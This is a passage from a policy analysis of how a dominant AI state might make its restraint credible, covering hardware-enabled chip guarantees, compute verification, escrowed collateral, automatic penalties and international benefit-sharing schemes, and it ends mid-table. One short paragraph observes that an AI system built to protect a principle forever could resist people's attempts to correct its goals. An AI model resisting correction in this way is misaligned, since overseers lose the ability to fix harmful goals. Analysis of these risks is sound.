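Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would put the limit in the chips. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can check it against a set of rules. The guarantee processor can also sign statements about the work, for example that a company trained a model with less than an agreed amount of computation, without revealing the model. If someone tries to open the enclosure, it wipes the secret keys and can blow fuses that ruin the AI chip. The guarantee processor could also require a software update every three months and block the chip if none arrived.

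Changing the rules could require several states' signatures, so that the leader could not rewrite them alone. But each state would worry that another had hidden a weakness in the design. Some people suspect the US National Security Agency of hiding weaknesses in two encryption standards. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests that two rival blocs could each supply a guarantee processor, and the device would lock if the processors' outputs differed. Countries outside both blocs could then trust the device unless they thought the rivals were colluding. This safeguard would fail if one bloc came to dominate the other.

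Inspectors would also have to watch the factories. Aarne and Petrie propose testing one finished device in every thousand, in some cases by imaging the chip in great detail. If a factory slipped in 1,000 compromised devices, the inspectors would have a 63 percent chance of sampling at least one. With 100, the chance would be less than 10 percent. Sampling would therefore make it risky to train a huge model on altered chips, but it would offer little protection against someone copying a finished model out of the system, which might require only one compromised device.

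Chips also cannot detect how people will use the results. A model that searches software for flaws performs the same computation whether its owner plans to repair or exploit them. Petrie and colleagues expect a very secure version of the technology to take several years to develop. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a determined state could probably defeat the security of current AI chips.

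Even if the technology worked, the leader would still need a reason to stay in the agreement. Petrie and colleagues estimate that an agreement would be stable if other states detect cheating early enough to keep the cheater's chance of winning the race at or below 75 percent, an uncontrolled race carries at least a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, and no state values winning at much more than 1.5 times the existing balance of power.

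A simplified calculation gives almost the same result. Count the existing balance as 1, and count both defeat and catastrophe as 0. Cheating is then worth

$$0.9 \times 0.75 \times 1.5 \approx 1.01$$

which is about the same as staying in the agreement. For a state that was certain to win, the 0.75 becomes 1 and cheating is worth 1.35. The agreement therefore holds among states that could still lose the race, and fails for a state that has a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) or is sure of getting one.

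A state with chip factories could leave the arrangement by making chips without the guarantee processor. No state currently has a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips, so other states would probably have time to react. A dominant state with automated industry might build such a supply chain much faster, and other states might no longer have any effective way to respond.

### Proving that nothing is hidden

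Limits on the leader's known data centres don't protect other countries if it also has a secret one. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into two tasks. Inspectors must check that declared uses of AI chips obey the rules, and that there are no undeclared uses at known or hidden sites. A state that wants to cheat only has to get past the weakest check, so if inspectors would catch 99 percent of false declarations but only 30 percent of hidden data centres, its best option would be to build a hidden data centre.

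Baker and colleagues think states could eventually use six largely independent layers of verification. One would be security features inside the chips. Two more would be devices attached from outside, one to intercept data passing between chips and the other to measure things such as power use. The remaining three would rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying.

If each of the six layers had an even chance of catching a violation, the violation would escape all of them less than 2 percent of the time. But Baker and colleagues say that violators will probably be able to circumvent the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. If only the other three layers worked, a violation would escape about 12 percent of the time.

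Even that may be too optimistic for a state with very capable AI, because whistleblowing and interviews work best when a project needs many people. A large data centre currently employs researchers, operators, technicians and suppliers, any of whom might talk. If AI did most of their work, a secret project might need only a few loyal staff. If each of the three layers then had a one in five chance of detecting a violation, about half of all violations would go undetected.

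Hidden projects may also become physically smaller. Baker and colleagues consider violations that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. Better chips and algorithms will reduce the number needed for a given result. If that number halved every year, a project that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 300 in five years. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for detecting hidden computing capacity, six of which include satellite surveillance. Satellite images may reveal a new building with its own power station, but they are unlikely to detect 300 chips in an ordinary office.

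For this reason Baker and colleagues doubt that verification could keep a particular capability out of reach indefinitely. They see it mainly as a way to watch the most advanced systems, so that countries can prepare defences before others catch up. A rival such as China could use that time to build defences, but a country without the industry to do so would gain much less from it.

The leader would also want to keep its secrets from the inspectors. Confidential computing, a security feature in some existing chips, can run an agreed test on a secret model and release only the result. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy technology. An international body could use the same method on behalf of countries that have no satellites or large intelligence agencies. But it would need the leader's permission to enter the data centres,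 which a dominant state could withdraw. Other countries would then know that something was wrong but could do little about it.

### Research and successor systems

An AI system could obey every limit and still help its owner become dominant through ordinary science. Suppose it designs better ocean sensors for climate research. Human engineers could use the same sensors to find submarines without the AI ever receiving a forbidden request. A limit broad enough to prevent this would also block much valuable research, so the leader would have strong reasons to reject it.

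*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible ways to check limits on AI research, some of them aimed at covert projects. Checking that no science anywhere in a country threatens another country's nuclear forces would be a much larger task. Aarne and Petrie think a treaty could cover foreseeable technologies, such as advanced missile defence. To catch unforeseen ones, inspectors would have to monitor the leader's entire research system. This might become possible if AI did most research on chips with guarantee processors, though it would be very intrusive.

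If lagging countries let the leader continue in return for a ban on the threats they can foresee, they may be far poorer and weaker by the time an unforeseen one appears, with little left to bargain with. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect that lagging countries might prefer to demand limits on the size of the lead while they still have leverage.

AI systems also help to build their successors, so each generation would have to pass the limit on to the next. Patell and Guest consider a system that refuses to help develop any successor that lacks the same guarantee. Even if each generation had a 95 percent chance of preserving the limit, the limit would have only a 60 percent chance of lasting through ten generations and a 36 percent chance of lasting through twenty.

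A more reliable method would have its own dangers. An AI system built to protect one principle forever could resist people's attempts to correct its goals if those goals turned out to be harmful. Someone could also use the same method to make a worse principle permanent, such as loyalty to a particular ruler.

### Active shields

In *Engines of Creation*, a 1980s book on nanotechnology, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed "active shields", which are weapons with built-in constraints that prevent or restrict their use for attack. For example, an interceptor might unlock only after its sensors had detected incoming missiles. The locks that stop anyone from firing American nuclear weapons without authorisation are a partial precedent, but they constrain individuals rather than the government that installed them, which can still open them.

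Patell and Guest argue that shields would reassure a rival only if it were confident that the weapons had the constraint and that the leader was not secretly building others without it. Shields would also have to make up most of the leader's arsenal. A country facing 1,000 shields and 200 ordinary missiles would still have to worry about the 200 missiles.

The shields would also need to recognise an attack correctly despite attempts to fool them. The owner might fake an attack to unlock its weapons for a first strike, while an enemy might hide a real attack to keep them locked. Each side would have an incentive to argue for a test that it secretly knew how to beat. Shields could also make mistakes without any deception. If a shield checked for an attack once a minute, with a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be about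 41 percent. A false alarm would unlock the weapons without firing them, but an owner who wanted to strike first could wait for one.

A geographical limit is easier to enforce, because the weapon only has to detect its own location. Patell and Guest give the example of a missile that disables itself when it enters a particular country's airspace. Such a limit would protect that country from that missile, but every other country would need to negotiate its own exclusion zone.

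Aarne and Petrie suggest that drones might be trained to distinguish attack from defence and to refuse offensive missions. They count this among their most speculative ideas, and the distinction is unclear even in principle. An army might call a raid on an enemy's missile bases defensive, although it could hardly say the same of permanently occupying the country.

A purely defensive weapon can also make its owner more dangerous. A leader that could intercept almost every missile fired at it would have much less to fear from retaliation and could attack with whatever ordinary weapons it had kept. Partly for this reason, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting missile defences in 1972. The United States withdrew from it in 2002 after giving six months' notice. An active shield would probably protect a nuclear-armed rival only if it could not stop that rival's retaliation,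 and few governments would want to buy one with that limit.

### Collateral held abroad

If the leader cannot make domination impossible, it could try to make it too expensive by placing assets in escrow. An independent third party would hold the assets and return them only if the leader kept its commitments. The assets would have to be worth as much as an aggressive leader would gain by domination, and they would have to stay in escrow for as long as the danger lasts. If the third party had to return them on a fixed date, the leader could wait until then to attack.

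Patell and Guest think AI chips could solve the problem of timing. The leader could keep many of its chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. If it attacked another country, the host could seize or destroy them. Another option is to return the assets several years after AI reaches an agreed level. This would protect a rival only temporarily, but the rival might use those years to catch up or negotiate a settlement.

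The Russian state assets frozen since 2022 show how much a determined government may be willing to lose. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Western governments froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves, nearly half the total and equal to about a sixth of Russia's annual output, but Russia kept fighting. The freeze is an imperfect test of escrow, because Russia had never pledged the money and may not have expected to lose access to it. Still, the prospect of getting the money back did not lead Russia to end the war.

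Russia had also prepared for sanctions by selling most of its American government bonds and building up gold at home in the years before the invasion. A state that planned to break a commitment would probably reduce its collateral first, so an escrow agreement would have to prevent withdrawals and treat an attempted withdrawal as a warning.

The holders of the Russian money were hesitant too. Governments used the income from the assets to support a $50 billion loan to Ukraine, but for years they did not confiscate the assets themselves. In December 2025 European Union leaders chose to borrow €90 billion for Ukraine instead of lending against the assets, partly because Belgium, which held most of them, feared lawsuits and Russian retaliation. A small country holding a dominant state's collateral would have far more to fear. If the dominant state expected the holder to be too afraid to confiscate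 the collateral, the collateral would not deter it.

### Growth and recovery by force

Collateral that is painful to lose today may be trivial to lose after rapid growth. A sixth of annual US output, or two months of production, is now roughly $5 trillion. If the economy grew by 30 percent a year for ten years, as in the earlier example, $5 trillion would equal about four days of production.

Chips could lose their importance even faster. The table assumes that the leader's total stock of chips doubles every year.

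| Collateral | At the start | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 trillion, as a share of annual output | 17% | 4.5% | 1.2% |
| A fixed number of chips, as a share of the leader's stock | 30% | 0.9% | 0.03% |
| 30% of all chips, including new ones | 30% | 30% | 30% |

The best remedy, shown in the last row, is to make the collateral grow with the economy. But this requires the leader to keep sending chips abroad. If it stopped, the share held abroad would fall from 30 percent to 15 percent after one year and below 4 percent after three. Other countries would see this happening, and at first they could still punish the leader by seizing the chips. Patell and Guest also suggest using assets that growth cannot make more abundant, such as treasured historical artefacts like an original copy of the Declaration of Independence. But an aggressive government might well give up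 such an artefact to rule the world.

The leader might also take its collateral back by force. Let $m$ be the value of the collateral, $V_D$ what an aggressive leader gains by domination, and $r$ the chance that it recovers the collateral before the host can destroy it. The collateral deters an aggressive leader only if

$$(1-r)m \ge V_D$$

If $V_D$ is 100 and the leader has an 80 percent chance of recovering the collateral, the collateral must be worth 500. At 99 percent, it must be worth 10,000. As the chance of recovery approaches certainty, the required value grows without limit. A dominant state would presumably find it easier to raid a data centre in a small country than to disarm a nuclear power.

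The host can make recovery harder by preparing to destroy the chips at the first sign of an attack on anyone. The leader would then have to strike its victim and the host at the same time. Having several hosts would make recovery harder still. Suppose five countries each had a switch that could disable all the chips, and the leader had an independent 80 percent chance of stopping each one in time. Its chance of stopping all five would be about 33 percent, and the required collateral would fall from 500 to about 150.

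But five switches also increase the risk that one will be used wrongly. If each country had a 2 percent chance each year of using its switch by mistake or for blackmail, the leader would face nearly a 10 percent chance each year of losing the chips even if it did nothing wrong. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would currently agree to give up so much control, and they are not sure that it should.

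### Penalties that trigger automatically

Automatic penalties would avoid the need for a brave foreign host. Under what Patell and Guest call automatic degradation, some of the leader's own assets would lock or destroy themselves if sensors found evidence that it had made a first strike. For example, a switch might cut the power to important military data centres. The agreement could set how long the assets stayed locked, so the penalty need not be permanent.

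A rival could try to trigger the penalty with false evidence and then attack while the leader's systems were down. The leader would therefore want a way to cancel the penalty, but an aggressive leader could also use it after a real first strike. The leader might also build new data centres without the switch. Building them could itself trigger the penalty, but only if the sensors could detect the new sites, so the problem of proving that nothing is hidden would remain. The switch would also be inside the territory of the state it was supposed to punish, where that state's best engineers and AI systems could try to disable it.

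The nearest diplomatic precedent is the snapback clause in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. The UN Security Council lifted sanctions in return for limits on Iran's nuclear programme. If a participant reported that Iran was seriously violating the deal, the sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. This reversed the usual effect of the veto. Russia could normally veto new sanctions on a partner, but under snapback any permanent member could ensure that the sanctions returned by vetoing the resolution to keep them lifted.

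Britain, France and Germany triggered the clause on 28 August 2025, less than two months before it was due to expire. A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted got only four of the Council's fifteen votes, and the sanctions returned at the end of September. Russia and China opposed this but could not block it because the return was automatic, whereas they could have vetoed new sanctions in an ordinary vote.

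The clause was less effective as a deterrent. Iran had been exceeding the deal's limits since 2019 despite the threat of snapback. When the sanctions returned, Iran, Russia and China rejected them as invalid, so their practical effect depended on which governments chose to enforce them. A penalty on a dominant state would have the same weakness, and enforcing it could also be extremely dangerous.

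The snapback clause also applied only to Iran. In 2018 the United States, the strongest party to the deal, withdrew and restored its own sanctions, although inspectors had found that Iran was complying. The United States faced no automatic penalty. Iran's main remedy was to stop meeting its own commitments, which gave the European governments their grounds for snapback.

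## Benefit sharing

A penalty can discourage a dominant state from attacking other countries, but it gives that state no reason to help them if they lose industries and income to foreign AI. One way to help is benefit sharing, which means deliberately giving other countries AI resources, access to AI systems or income from AI, without much change in relative power. Ordinary exports don't count, since companies would sell abroad anyway. A veto over how the leading state uses its AI would change relative power, so it counts as power-sharing.

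The payments need not be large for the leader. In the earlier growth example, the leader's output rises from 25 to 345 in ten years, while everyone else's rises from 75 to 91. If the leader then gave away 1 percent of its output, the others' income would rise by about 3.8 percent. The leader's economy, growing at 30 percent a year, would make up that loss in two weeks, and its income would still be 3.6 times the others' combined income, down from 3.8. Giving away just under 3 percent would raise the others' income to what it would have been if nobody had become dominant and they had grown by 3 percent a year.

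At the start of the decade, the same 1 percent would have added only 0.3 percent to the others' income. A fixed share of output therefore helps more as the gap widens, whereas fixed collateral becomes a weaker guarantee. But by then the leader also needs the other countries less and may see no reason to pay.

### Resources, access and money

AI developers need computing power, skilled people, data and knowledge of training methods, and a leading state could share any of these. Dennis and colleagues suggest that governments could pool chips, much as European countries pooled money for the physics laboratory CERN, and give developers in poorer countries time on them. A government or cloud company could also subsidise rented computing so recipients would not have to buy hardware. Training centres and research grants would build local skills. A data trust could license a country's data to AI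 companies and collect part of what they earn from it.

Programmers and local companies would gain first. They might build things that the large developers neglect, such as medical tools in local languages or models that run on a weak internet connection. But each resource is of limited use without the others. A country with plenty of chips gains little if it has few engineers, and engineers often leave. In 2022, reportedly only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India had stayed there. Of these resources, the leading state is least likely to give up computing power, because it cannot use chips that it has lent out.

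The leader gives up less by sharing access to finished AI systems. Governments could subsidise subscriptions, as donors subsidise vaccines for poor countries, or companies could charge less in poorer places. In January 2025 a paid ChatGPT account cost $20 a month everywhere, which was at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries. Lower prices would help, though customers in rich countries might disguise their location to get them. People who are offline would not benefit. Only 37 percent of people in sub-Saharan Africa used the internet in 2023, so Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with cables, phone masts and affordable devices.

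Money is the most flexible form of sharing, because recipients can spend it on clinics or roads if they need those more than AI. A government could tax AI profits and increase its foreign aid, or several governments could create a global fund. A public body could also buy shares in AI companies and pay out the dividends internationally. The shares would probably gain value as AI disrupted more of the economy, so they would be a kind of insurance against that disruption. Cash can reach the poorest people directly, but voters and shareholders can easily see what it costs them. Someone has to decide whether it goes to households or to governments, some of which might steal it.

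These forms differ in how much control the leader keeps:

| Benefit | Who gains first | Cost to the leader | Can the leader take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing credits | Developers | Chips it could use itself | Yes, at once |
| Chips delivered abroad | Developers and data-centre owners | Chips and some control over their use | Only by force or through built-in controls |
| Subsidised access to a model | People with internet and some skill | Running costs | Yes, at once |
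| Downloadable model weights | Developers anywhere, including rivals | Its exclusive hold on the model | No |
| Yearly cash payments | Households or governments | Money | It can stop paying |
| Shares in its AI companies | Whoever receives the dividends | Part of future profits | It could tax or seize them |

The benefits that a recipient can rely on most are often the most dangerous to share. For example, nobody can recall a model's weights once a terrorist group has downloaded them. If more countries had frontier-level resources, more developers could also be under pressure to skip safety tests. Dennis and colleagues think the harm could in some cases outweigh all the benefits. Their main remedies are to give access through a monitored service and to favour narrow tools, such as a program that only recognises crop diseases, which can be very useful to farmers but wouldn't help anyone design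 a pathogen.

Sharing may also be redundant where markets already spread AI. If a government pays for $20-a-month subscriptions and four in five recipients would have bought one anyway, it spends $100 a month for each additional user. In a country where almost nobody could otherwise subscribe, the same subsidy would cost close to $20 a month per additional user.

### How motives change the design

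Governments and campaigners support benefit sharing for different reasons. Some want to make poor people better off, and others want countries to be able to develop and regulate AI for themselves. Leading states often want allies, customers or support for their rules. These aims can overlap, but they lead to different programmes.

A government with $1 billion to spend that cares only about welfare might give $100 each to 10 million very poor people, or connect villages to the internet. If it wants recipients to build their own AI, it could buy them about 33,000 H100 chips at $30,000 each. That is less than half the estimated capacity of Huawei's site at Horinger, and the recipients would still need buildings, electricity and engineers. A government pursuing strategic interests would probably lend the money to a friendly country to buy chips and cloud services from the lender's own companies.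 The lender would get most of the money back, and its companies would gain customers.

The leading state might also attach conditions, such as a ban on developing competing models or a requirement to use one company's cloud. Dennis and colleagues warn that such terms could leave a country less able to develop its own technology than before. As a precedent, they cite the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism, under which many transfers of green technology came with intellectual property clauses that made it hard for recipients to adapt what they received.

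Two American think tanks have openly stated strategic aims. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended using chips as leverage to "cut smart deals with geopolitical swing states", with better terms for partners such as India, Israel and Poland. CNAS (2025) advised the government to support useful AI applications abroad, partly to reduce other countries' demand for their own frontier computing power. It also wanted safeguards to stop Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates from overtaking the United States in computing power. This may be sensible American policy, and people abroad could still benefit from the applications, but a policy meant to make other countries self-reliant would aim to increase their computing power.

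Dennis and colleagues describe how a leading state could restrict exports of a technology that would otherwise have spread through trade, then ease the restrictions in return for concessions. The recipient would be better off than under the restrictions, but it could be worse off than if the leader had never imposed them. Lagging countries should therefore be wary of counting the removal of an export control as a gift.

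### Sharing as a bargain

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a large bargain of this kind in a 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would use its control of the chip supply chain to get ahead in AI and build military superiority. It would offer the benefits of AI to more and more countries in return for their support for its strategy. Eventually, even its adversaries would be better off accepting the offer than continuing to compete. Amodei later described the 2024 essay, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, as the dream of a civilisation that had already dealt with the risks.

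The magazine Current Affairs objects that this "entente" divides the world too simply into good democracies and bad autocracies. Tegmark argues in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the entente would also damage American security, mainly because nobody yet knows how to control the systems that the coalition would be racing to build. Lagging countries have a further reason to worry, because the coalition would become militarily superior before the last countries joined and could then offer them whatever terms it liked.

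*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes an agreement in which member states would regulate the most advanced AI in their own countries to prevent catastrophes. The members that gained most from AI would share the benefits with the others, especially those in the Global South. All members would also work together to prevent non-members from obtaining dangerous AI. A member that broke the safety rules could lose access to advanced chips and models. This threat is credible because the United States and its democratic allies in Asia and Europe contribute more than 90 percent of the value of the chip supply chain.

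Under this plan, benefit sharing compensates countries for giving something up. They could choose among subsidised AI models, help adapting them to local needs, computing power to run them, training and cash. O'Keefe wants the likely recipients to help write the terms from the start, partly because many people in the Global South feel that similar nuclear programmes gave them too little.

O'Keefe worries most about recipients who might take the chips or model weights and then leave the agreement. Recipients worry that the leader will stop providing benefits once it becomes dominant. Suppose a country closes an AI programme worth 10 in return for benefits worth 4 a year. It needs two and a half years to break even. If the benefits stop after one year, the country has lost 6 and may be unable to restart its programme.

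The usual remedy is to proceed in stages. China could suspend its largest training runs without dismantling its data centres, for example, and restart them if the United States stopped paying. This works as long as restarting is a real threat. If the United States had meanwhile moved years ahead, an idle data centre full of old chips would give China little protection. Paying countries to stop could also encourage others to start AI programmes they didn't otherwise want, so that they would be paid to stop too.

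Another gap in *Chips for Peace* is that it relies on governments to regulate private companies. O'Keefe accepts that governments may be much less willing to regulate their own military projects, and the leading state's government would be the one most likely to misuse a decisive strategic advantage (DSA). Allies that control essential parts of the supply chain could press it to obey the rules, but only until it could make those parts itself.

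A credible promise to share could still make the period before dominance safer. Suppose two states have equal chances of winning a prize worth 100, and one can raise its chance to 60 percent by neglecting safety, which adds some risk of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. If the loser gets nothing, neglecting safety raises that state's expected gain as long as the added risk is below about 17 percent. If the winner gives the loser 30, the added risk must be below about 7 percent. The numbers are made up, but in general states have less reason to take risks to win when losing matters less.

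What the winner shares also matters. Dennis and colleagues point to models of AI competition in which sharing technology makes racing worse, because it gives a state that had been too far behind to compete a real chance of winning. Sharing money is less likely to have this effect, although a rival could use a large enough payment to buy chips. The loser also has to believe that it will get its share, which again raises the problem of whether the winner will keep its promise.

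### The Windfall Clause

A company could make a similar promise before it knew whether it would ever have to pay. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, propose that AI developers commit themselves in advance to giving away part of any extremely large profits for the benefit of humanity. The payments work like income tax brackets, except that the brackets depend on the size of the world economy:

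| Annual profit as a share of world output | Share of the profit in this bracket that the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

A longer report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute defines profits as income before income tax, and gives 1 percent of world output as a rough threshold for a windfall. In the 2019 paper's example, world output is $268 trillion in 2060 and one company makes a profit of $5 trillion. The company pays nothing on the first $268 billion, 1 percent on the next $2.4 trillion and 20 percent on the remaining $2.3 trillion, for a total of $488 billion, or just under a tenth of its profit.

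The promise is cheap to make because such profits are unlikely and far away. In 2019, O'Keefe and colleagues estimated its expected cost at about $650 million for a company with a 1 percent chance of reaching them. The largest corporate donor of 2015, the drug company Gilead, gave about $414 million, adjusted for inflation. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that American courts should judge the promise by its expected cost when the company makes it, as they do with share options. For example, Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg options in 2005, when investors valued the whole company at $100 million, and they eventually earned him more than $5.3 billion.

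A company can sign the Windfall Clause without waiting for a new law, and the money can go abroad, whereas governments spend most of their tax revenue at home. O'Keefe and colleagues still accept that taxing the profits might be better overall.

In the growth example, world output after ten years is 436. If a single company earned 10 percent of that as profit, it would owe nearly 8, enough to raise income outside the leading state by almost 9 percent. If ten companies earned 1 percent each, their combined profit would be the same, but together they would owe only about 0.4, which would raise that income by less than half a percent. Competition among the ten might lower prices and help customers in other ways, but the clause itself would transfer very little. Basing the threshold on all signatories' combined profits would avoid this problem.

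The clause also needs someone to enforce it. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that companies could use creative accounting or refuse to pay. The legal critique *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem* examines how well a court could respond by awarding damages or ordering the company to do what it promised. Both remedies would normally depend on courts that can reach the company's assets. If most of the assets were in a dominant state, its government could cancel the debt by law or take over the company. A Windfall Clause therefore protects other countries much better against a company that wants to keep the windfall than against a state that does.

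### What AI companies have promised

No AI developer is known to have adopted the Windfall Clause. OpenAI once had a similar structure, which capped investors' returns and left anything above the cap to a nonprofit. In October 2025 it replaced this with an ordinary shareholding for the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. The Future of Life Institute (2026) reports that the foundation still controls the company, held shares worth about $130 billion, and will receive more if the company reaches a valuation milestone. The foundation plans to spend an initial $25 billion on health and on making society more resilient to AI.

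The nearest equivalent today is a fund that Anthropic announced on 18 October 2026. According to Sultan and Shah's *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund*, the company will put 5 percent of its shares into the fund if its stockholders approve. The board may add another 2 percent each time the company's value rises by 50 percent above a baseline it has not yet disclosed. Anthropic was worth close to $1 trillion earlier in the year, so 5 percent would be about $50 billion.

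The fund would have money long before any company earned 1 percent of world output, which is an advantage over the Windfall Clause. But the increases are optional, and Anthropic has not promised any share to people outside the United States. *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*, an Associated Press story published by Boston 25 News, reports that the company might give to nonprofits or pay "specific populations" directly. The fund will be a limited liability company, which has to disclose less than a charitable foundation and does not have to spend a minimum amount each year. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told the Associated Press that the announcement was more a statement of intent than an action.

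Most of the American debate is about sharing AI wealth with Americans. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that could pay returns directly to citizens. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026) describes a suggestion by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that leading AI companies give 5 percent of their equity to an American sovereign fund. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) raises the possibility that Anthropic and OpenAI are partly seeking insurance against regulation and Chinese competition. If so, they have good reason to favour Americans, whose government can regulate them, over people in countries such as Kenya or Bangladesh, whose governments can offer no such insurance.

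### The Marshall Plan and Atoms for Peace

The Marshall Plan is the most encouraging precedent for generous sharing by a very strong state. Between 1948 and 1952, the United States gave about $13 billion, mostly in grants, to sixteen countries in Western Europe. This was a little over 1 percent of American output a year, close to the share in the growth example. By the end of the plan, industrial production in those countries was more than a third above its prewar level.

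The economists Bradford DeLong and Barry Eichengreen argued in 1991 that the Marshall Plan paid for too little investment and rebuilding to explain much of Western Europe's recovery. They gave more credit to the conditions attached to the aid, which pushed governments to balance their budgets, relax price controls and trade more with each other. If they are right, a country that received AI income without the institutions to use it well might gain much less than Western Europe did.

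American aid also gave the United States a way to put pressure on recipients. When Dutch troops tried to crush the Indonesian republic in December 1948, the United States suspended Marshall aid meant for the Dutch East Indies, and members of Congress threatened to cut off aid to the Netherlands itself. The Dutch government recognised Indonesian independence a year later. Most people would now approve of that result, but a dominant state could use the same kind of pressure for a much worse purpose.

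The United States also wanted customers for its exports and allies against the Soviet Union, and a state with a DSA might need neither.

O'Keefe had Atoms for Peace in mind as the precedent. In a speech to the United Nations in December 1953, President Eisenhower offered to share the peaceful uses of nuclear energy. The United States then helped dozens of countries train scientists and build research reactors, and exported roughly 25 tonnes of highly enriched uranium to about thirty of them. The speech also led to the creation in 1957 of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes civilian nuclear technology and inspects it for signs of military use.

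The programme brought medical isotopes, research and trained engineers to many countries that later built no weapons, but it also helped some that did. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor from Canada that used American heavy water, although it had promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes. By then more than a thousand Indian scientists had trained at American nuclear facilities. Political scientists still disagree about how typical India was. Matthew Fuhrmann found that civilian nuclear help made weapons programmes more likely, while Nicholas Miller found that nuclear energy programmes rarely led to weapons.

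India could use peaceful nuclear assistance to build a bomb because it owned the reactor and had its own experts. A supplier that wanted to prevent this would keep the equipment at home and sell only the electricity. The AI equivalent would be to keep the model weights and sell only the model's outputs. This would reduce the risk of misuse, but recipients would depend entirely on the supplier.

### Programmes in 2026

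Governments have so far shared very little. According to Dennis and colleagues, the American export credit agency approved nearly $8 million between January 2020 and September 2023 to help countries buy American AI technology. In 2023 the United States, Britain, Canada and the Gates Foundation helped fund a programme worth about $100 million for AI in Africa. A year later the American government pledged another $100 million through its Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI. One percent of American output would be about $300 billion a year, more than a thousand times these sums combined. Dennis and colleagues concluded in 2025 that no existing initiative was large or inclusive enough to count as a global scheme.

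American policy has since moved further towards sales. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to support export packages that combine American chips, models, security and applications, with help from government loans and guarantees. The packages could help buyers, particularly if the loans are cheap, but they go to countries that can pay, and their stated purpose is to extend American leadership in AI. That year the administration also cancelled most of the programmes run by USAID, the American aid agency, and then closed it. Countries that had planned around that aid lost it within months, although the United States had not become poorer.

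China makes a similar offer, which it presents as support for development. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative promises poorer countries infrastructure and access to AI, and in July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. O'Keefe expects that Chinese aid with fewer conditions could make it harder to recruit members for *Chips for Peace*. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have also released the weights of strong models for anyone to download. They did this largely for commercial reasons, but users abroad can keep the models whatever the Chinese government later decides.

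The United Nations has the broadest membership but the least money. Its secretary-general, António Guterres, has proposed a voluntary global fund of up to $3 billion to build AI skills, data and computing power in developing countries. Even if governments and companies contributed the full amount, it would provide less than 50 cents per person in low- and middle-income countries. A small fund could still help by training officials and technicians, since a few hundred people who understand AI contracts might keep a poor country from signing some very bad ones.

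### Who keeps control

Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, argue that benefit-sharing schemes are likely to strengthen the leading states. They say the word "sharing" may hide a relationship of dependence, and that calling the proceeds "benefits" ignores what AI companies extracted from other countries to produce them. They compare benefit sharing to foreign aid as a form of soft power, but fewer middle powers can supply AI than can give aid, so poorer countries may have to choose between an American patron and a Chinese one.

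Benefit sharing has had disappointing results in other fields. Countries that supply genetic material for medical research usually fail to get a fair share of the resulting products, such as treatments for pandemic diseases, despite several international agreements. Space exploration was also supposed to benefit all humankind, but poorer countries have gained little from it economically.

This criticism is hard to dispute as an account of who holds power, but it does not show that recipients would be better off refusing the benefits. A cheap medical AI could save a child's life even if the United States provided it for selfish reasons. The danger comes later, if the recipient's government closes a clinic that offered an alternative and the supplier then raises its demands. Wiaterek and Snoeij want India and other countries with large markets to negotiate better terms on behalf of poorer ones.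 That may be possible now, while AI companies still need those markets.

Foreign aid after the Cold War suggests how a leading state might behave once it no longer needs allies. When the Cold War ended, rich countries lost one of their main reasons to compete for poor countries' support. Their official aid fell from 0.33 percent of national income in 1992 to 0.22 percent in 1997, even though they were getting richer. Budget problems at home explain part of the fall. Aid didn't disappear, so compassion and habit clearly matter too. But a fall of a third in five years is a reason not to expect a dominant state to be generous just because it can easily afford to be.

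Recipients can partly protect themselves by asking for things they can keep. Trained people, power stations, downloaded models and savings would all remain useful after the payments stopped. If the leader in the growth example paid 1 percent of its output every year for ten years, and the others invested all of it at home or in third countries at 5 percent a year, they would end up with assets worth about 17 percent of their annual income. If they instead bought shares in the leader's companies, and these grew as fast as its economy, the assets would be worth about 38 percent. But a dominant leader could seize those shares. A cautious country would probably hold both kinds of asset, and move more of its savings out of the leader's reach as the leader came closer to dominance.

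## Access that the leading state can withdraw

Revocability is how quickly a giver can take a benefit back and how little it loses by doing so. A benefit is highly revocable if the leading state can end it within a day with little loss to itself, and barely revocable if ending it would take years or an invasion. A slow withdrawal gives the recipient time to find a replacement, and a government that would lose heavily by withdrawing a benefit can't easily threaten to do so.

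The table runs roughly from the most revocable form of access to the least:

| Form of access | How the leader could end it | When the recipient would feel it |
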